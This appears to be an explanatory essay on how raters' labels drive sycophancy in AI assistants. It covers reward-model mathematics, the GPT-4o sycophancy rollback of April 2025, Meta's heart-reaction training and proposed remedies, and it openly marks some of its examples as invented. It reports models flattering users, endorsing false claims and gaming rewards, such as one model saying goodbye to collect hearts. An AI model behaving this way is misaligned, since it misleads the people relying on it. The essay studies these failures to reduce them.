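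It isn't clear that the stricter verdicts were better. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. These were ratings of harm, so they don't show whether filtering would make labels reward agreement more or less.

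Filtering out inconsistent raters could easily make the labels reward agreement more. Suppose a company shows its raters the same 20 pairs again a week later. Someone who always picks the answer that sides with the asker will repeat all 20 choices. Someone who works out the café's costs each time, and occasionally slips, might repeat 17. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss people who steadily apply their own reading of a word, such as taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive. Repeated pairs can still catch people who click at random, but only pairs with a known answer can expose a steady preference for agreement.

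### The missing experiment

None of these audits can show whether outsiders give less biased labels than askers, because no dataset has both groups rating the same answers. An experiment that could show this would vary both who rates the answers and which guidelines they follow.

Each participant would bring a few real requests, each containing a claim that specialists can check, such as a budget or a belief about a medicine. Checkable claims avoid the need to use other outsiders' opinions as the standard. The specialists would mark each claim right or wrong without seeing any votes. One model would then write two answers to each request, similar in length and warmth, one agreeing with the claim and the other disputing it.

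Every participant would rate the answers to her own requests and to some of the other participants', much as searchers did in the Sheffield study by Wakeling and colleagues. Since the same people act as askers and outsiders, a difference between the two roles can't come from hiring different kinds of people. Half the participants, chosen at random, would pick the better answer without further instructions, and the other half would follow guidelines that make them assess the claim before choosing.

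This table gives invented results for cases where the asker is wrong, as the share of votes for the answer that agrees with her.

| | Plain guidelines | Claim-first guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Rating answers to her own request | 57% | 47% |
| Rating answers to someone else's | 53% | 46% |

Using outsiders would reduce votes for the wrong answer by 4 points with plain guidelines, but by only 1 point with claim-first guidelines. A company with results like these might therefore do better to rewrite its instructions than to replace its raters. The researchers would also need the same table for cases where the asker is right, to check whether the new guidelines teach people to reject sound claims.

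Differences of this size are realistic. Prolific's two estimates of how much voters reward flattery correspond to win rates of 57% and 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.57\times0.43+0.53\times0.47\,]}{(0.57-0.53)^2} \approx 2{,}400 \text{ votes}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The calculation assumes independent votes, but each person would cast several. If everyone brings four requests and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, which raises the total to about 3,150 votes, or just under 800 people for each version of the guidelines. Having askers and outsiders rate the same pairs should reduce the number somewhat, because some pairs are easier than others for everyone.

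Testing whether the guidelines shrink the gap between askers and outsiders takes more votes. In the invented table the gap falls from 4 points to 1, and detecting that 3-point change would take about 8,600 votes in each of the four groups, or more if some people vote repeatedly.

A small pilot could still be worthwhile, because the gap may be much larger when an asker is wrong about something personal. In the invented park example, the person who left the rubbish chose the validating answer 62% of the time, while an outsider chose it 35% of the time. About 50 votes per group would be enough to detect a difference of that size.

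## Mixing label sources and training on them

A reward model's slight preference for agreement can become a much stronger tendency in the assistant. In the invented park example, suppose that before preference training the assistant sides with the person who left the rubbish in 30% of its answers and corrects them in 70%. A reward model trained on askers' labels scored the validating answer 0.5 points higher than the correcting one, and one trained on outsiders' labels scored it 0.6 points lower. The effect of either difference on the assistant depends on how strongly the developer trains it to get high scores.

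### How a small gap in scores grows

Shapira and colleagues worked this out for a common form of preference training, in which the developer rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the assistant for drifting too far from where it started. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ an answer and $r(x,y)$ its reward. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the assistant gives that answer before this stage, and let $\beta$ be the optimisation pressure, meaning how much reward counts against staying put. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is

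$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the asker and 0 for one that corrects them. The share of agreeing answers changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if the assistant's agreeing answers tend to have higher $e^{\beta r}$ than its correcting ones. On the right, $p$ is the share of agreeing answers at the start, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers.

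Suppose that in the park example every correcting answer scores 0 and, under the askers' labels, every agreeing answer scores 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, $m_0$ is 1, and $Z$ is $0.3\times1.65+0.7$, or about 1.19. The share of agreeing answers rises by $0.21\times0.65/1.19$, or 11 percentage points.

| Reward model trained on | Score gap | Agreeing answers before | After, $\beta=1$ | After, $\beta=4$ |
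|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askers' labels | +0.5 | 30% | 41% | 76% |
| Outsiders' labels | −0.6 | 30% | 19% | 4% |

The term $p(1-p)$ means that training changes the assistant's behavior less when $p$ is already close to 0 or 1. If the assistant had sided with the litterer only 1% of the time, training with the askers' reward model at $\beta = 1$ would raise that to 1.6%.

When $\beta$ is small, the change is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean gap. Under light training, sycophancy rises if the mean gap is positive and falls if it is negative. Under heavy training, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5, one in ten is charming and scores +1, and corrections average 0. The mean gap is −0.35,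 and at $\beta = 1$ agreement falls from 30% to 26%. At $\beta = 4$ it rises to 71%, because the assistant has learned to write the charming kind. A developer could therefore see sycophancy fall in a lightly trained version and rise after a longer run.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues split factual questions into those where a reward model scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average and those where it scored answers that corrected the user higher. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, choosing with the same reward model made the answers more sycophantic on the first set of questions and less sycophantic on the second.

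### From raters' choices to the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace a biased score to pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The raters' bias, $B$, is the average over these pairs of the log-odds $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters well, the mean gap is positive exactly when $B$ is positive. If the formula describes them only roughly, the mean gap is guaranteed to be positive only when $B$ is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

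This is different from counting votes. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the votes, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins 1%. Agreement takes 54% of all votes, a margin of about +8 points. But the average log-odds are $(9\times0.41-4.6)/10$, or about −0.1, so the reward model will score agreement slightly *lower* on average. An agreeability margin is a useful warning, but an auditor can't tell from it for certain which way training will push.

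### Subtracting a penalty

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. The developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim, where

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

With the askers' labels in the park example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. With the occasional charming answer and $\beta = 4$, $\lambda$ is 0.43, even though the mean gap was already negative. The researchers prove that, among all assistants that agree with false claims no more than before, this penalty gives the one closest to the assistant ordinary training produces, so it keeps as much as possible of what else it learned from the labels.

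They have not trained an assistant this way, and they call this part of their work theoretical. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty when picking the best of several answers. The practical difficulty is that a person or model has to detect agreement reliably and know that the claim is false. An assistant under strong optimization pressure may also find agreeing answers that the detector misses. The penalty only stops this stage from increasing sycophancy, so an assistant that already wrongly sided with people 30% of the time would continue to do so.

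### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 with little idea that anything was wrong. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

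OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and users' choices between two answers, so it was checking the update with much the same kind of first-party judgement it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the A/B test.

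Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

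*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account (29 April), focuses on feedback. It describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The longer account of 2 May says more about testing. In it, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and try some versions first with users who volunteer. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

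In its early assessment of the episode, OpenAI described user feedback as only one of several likely contributors. People often cite the episode as proof that users' votes make models sycophantic, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It didn't say how much the thumbs ratings counted or give results for a version trained without them, so nobody outside the company can separate their effect from that of the other contributors. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

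Giving weight to long-term satisfaction seems sensible but may not be enough. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful throughout.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta has published a much fuller account of training on users' reactions, including the weights and results that OpenAI left out. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people add to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely associated with people still using the chatbot in their second week.

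Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with three reward models at once. One scored helpfulness, using annotators' comparisons, another scored safety, and the third predicted hearts. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts.

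| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts come from a live test with at least a million prompts per version. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness scores come from the annotator-trained reward model. By that measure, the aggressive version lost a lot of what annotators valued and gained only a small number of hearts.

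A model trained on reactions can learn to repeat words that merely tend to accompany them. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and in one example it did so on every turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This matters for advice, because a question is often the best reply to someone who has told only their side of a quarrel.

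Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so their experiment is indirect evidence about it. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length changed little. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. More worryingly, the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. If it scored two answers to the café owner, one accepting her $800 profit figure and one correcting it, the scores would probably depend on the answers' warmth.

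Han and colleagues mention two precedents for this kind of training, JUICER and BlenderBot 3x, which used feedback from people chatting with a model to correct its poor replies. Their own work used far more data and turned the reactions into a reward.

### When users' labels outweigh outsiders'

Suppose a company has one reward model trained on outsiders' labels and another trained on users' labels. For requests where the asker is wrong, the outsiders' model gives agreement a score of −0.20 relative to correction, and the users' model gives it +0.30. (These numbers are invented.) If $w$ is the weight on users, the combined score for agreement is

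$$(1-w)(-0.20) + w(0.30) = -0.20 + 0.50\,w$$

which turns positive once $w$ passes 40%. The table shows what happens to an assistant that starts out agreeing wrongly 30% of the time.

| Weight on users | Combined score for agreement | Wrong agreement, $\beta=1$ | Wrong agreement, $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 26% | 16% |
| 20% | −0.10 | 28% | 22% |
| 40% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | +0.10 | 32% | 39% |
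| 100% | +0.30 | 37% | 59% |

More training reduces wrong agreement on one side of 40% and increases it on the other, though nothing abrupt happens at 40% itself. OpenAI's explanation fits this pattern, since adding a signal from users and weakening the primary signal would both shift the mixture toward the users. We can't tell from what OpenAI published whether GPT-4o crossed such a line.

A company can cross this threshold unintentionally. If it pools all its labels and trains a single reward model, the threshold is still about 40%, but the users' weight now depends on how many labels each group supplies. With ten thousand comparisons from contractors and a million from users, the users' weight is 99%. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. If the users' reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, so that agreement gets +0.60, the threshold drops to 25%.

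### Weighting, filtering or keeping scores apart

The simplest remedy is to give users less weight. At 30%, the combined score for agreement is −0.05, which looks safe. But the −0.20 and +0.30 could be averages over two very different kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Outsiders' score for agreement | Users' score for agreement | Threshold | Combined score at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | −0.35 | +0.15 | 70% | −0.20 |
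| Quarrels | −0.05 | +0.45 | 10% | +0.10 |

With these numbers, the company would be training its assistant to take the asker's side in quarrels. Cutting users' share to 5% would fix that, but would also lose most of what they know about their own budgets. Setting the weight separately for each kind of request makes more sense. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend checking preference data by the soundness of the claim, the asker's openness to correction and the subject, then reweighting it so that pressure to agree doesn't build up where people need correcting. They didn't train a model on reweighted data, so how much this would help is unknown.

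Filtering removes the bad labels and leaves the rest at full weight. A score of +0.30 means that users choose the agreeing answer in about 574 of 1,000 cases where they are wrong. Deleting 148 of those votes would bring the score to zero, but the company has to identify which ones to delete, and AI graders often disagree about which of two answers agrees more with the user. Han and colleagues tried filtering for a related problem. Users rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse, so they used a small safety classifier to remove such examples. The filter made only a marginal difference, and they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward.

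Keeping the reward models separate seems the most promising of the three approaches, because the company can then decide what each model can influence. As an example, here are three answers to the café owner, with invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Outsiders | Users | Users weighted 50% | Users weighted 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the $800 profit, praises the plan | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | **0.69** |
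| Corrects the profit, argues against closing on Sundays | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Corrects the profit, plans a six-day week | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.65** | 0.63 |

A weighted average picks the third answer when users' ratings get 50% of the weight, and the flattering one when they get 70%. If the company requires a score of at least 0.5 from outsiders and lets users choose among the answers that pass, the third answer wins and the weight no longer matters. Users can still express their preference about the Sundays. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for future work, in which hearts would count only when a reply is already very helpful. The company's rule fails if outsiders don't notice the missing rent, because the flattering answer would then pass their threshold.

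### Adding examples where flattery loses

A company can also create new training pairs that teach the reward model to penalize a particular fault. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. Then they fine-tuned reward models on these pairs, with the original winner still labeled as the better answer.

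To test the extra training, the researchers compared each reward model's choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs before the training and 32.5% after. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. On sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attributed this to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did before the extra training.

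That result may be what a company wants for this purpose. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, so a reward model that learns to avoid it will disagree with them more. With only 100 pairs, the rise could also be chance. The examples themselves are a bigger weakness. The sample sycophantic answer gushes over an "insightful question" about exercise, and a reward model could learn to reject gushing without learning to check the asker's claim. Pairs built around claims would be more useful, such as the matched sales and profit versions of the café owner's request.

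### How much do the labels matter?

Preference training often had little effect on sycophancy in tests by Yang and colleagues, though all of the above assumes a large effect. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 on three benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how far it reassures people and accepts their assumptions when giving advice. The table gives the scores, in percent, before and after preference training.

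| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | **60.5 → 63.8** | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | **79.6 → 81.8** | **84.8 → 92.0** |
| Reassures and accepts assumptions | 76.6 → 74.2 | **83.9 → 87.9** | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The score rose in the four comparisons in bold, but the average increase over all nine was 0.3 points. Some models had little room to get worse. SmolLM3, for example, already sided with 92% of opinions. OLMo 3's score for siding with opinions rose most after the preference stage, from 81.8 to 93.5, during training on problems that a program can check.

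The kind of sycophancy can change even when the total does not. On forum posts where readers had blamed the poster, OLMo 3's preference stage raised the share of replies offering emotional validation by 13.6 points but cut the share accepting the poster's framing by 17.2. The replies became warmer and questioned the poster's account more often, which most people would probably call an improvement.

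Much of the preference data in *Don't Blame The Preferences* doesn't seem to have come from people choosing between answers. Two of OLMo 3's four preference sets are named "llm_judged" and "delta_learning". The first name suggests an AI judge, and the second probably refers to pairs labeled on the assumption that a stronger model's answer beats a weaker one's. One of SmolLM3's two sets has a large and a very small Qwen model in its title, which suggests the same method. The other is Tülu 3's preference mixture, whose component sets have names that show where the requests came from, but not who or what picked the winning answers.

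Even these labels leaned toward sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with siding with the user, then measured how strongly the training texts activated it. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were all used in supervised fine-tuning.

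The researchers also checked one set of human choices, in which Reddit users voted on replies to other people's posts. The preferred reply triggered the pattern more strongly in only about 52% of pairs, and the average difference was a quarter to a half of that in the models' own preference data. The comparison is rough because people wrote the replies, but it suggests that outsiders' votes needn't be worse than AI labels in this respect.

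None of this shows that first-party labels are harmless, because none of the three models is known to have learned from people rating answers to their own questions. The fine-tuning examples may even contain some of that influence indirectly, because larger commercial models wrote many of them, as Yang and colleagues point out, and those models had already been through preference training. The developers have released a version of each model from every training stage, so a researcher could take one model from just before its preference stage and train two copies on the same pairs of answers, one with the askers' labels and the other with outsiders' labels.
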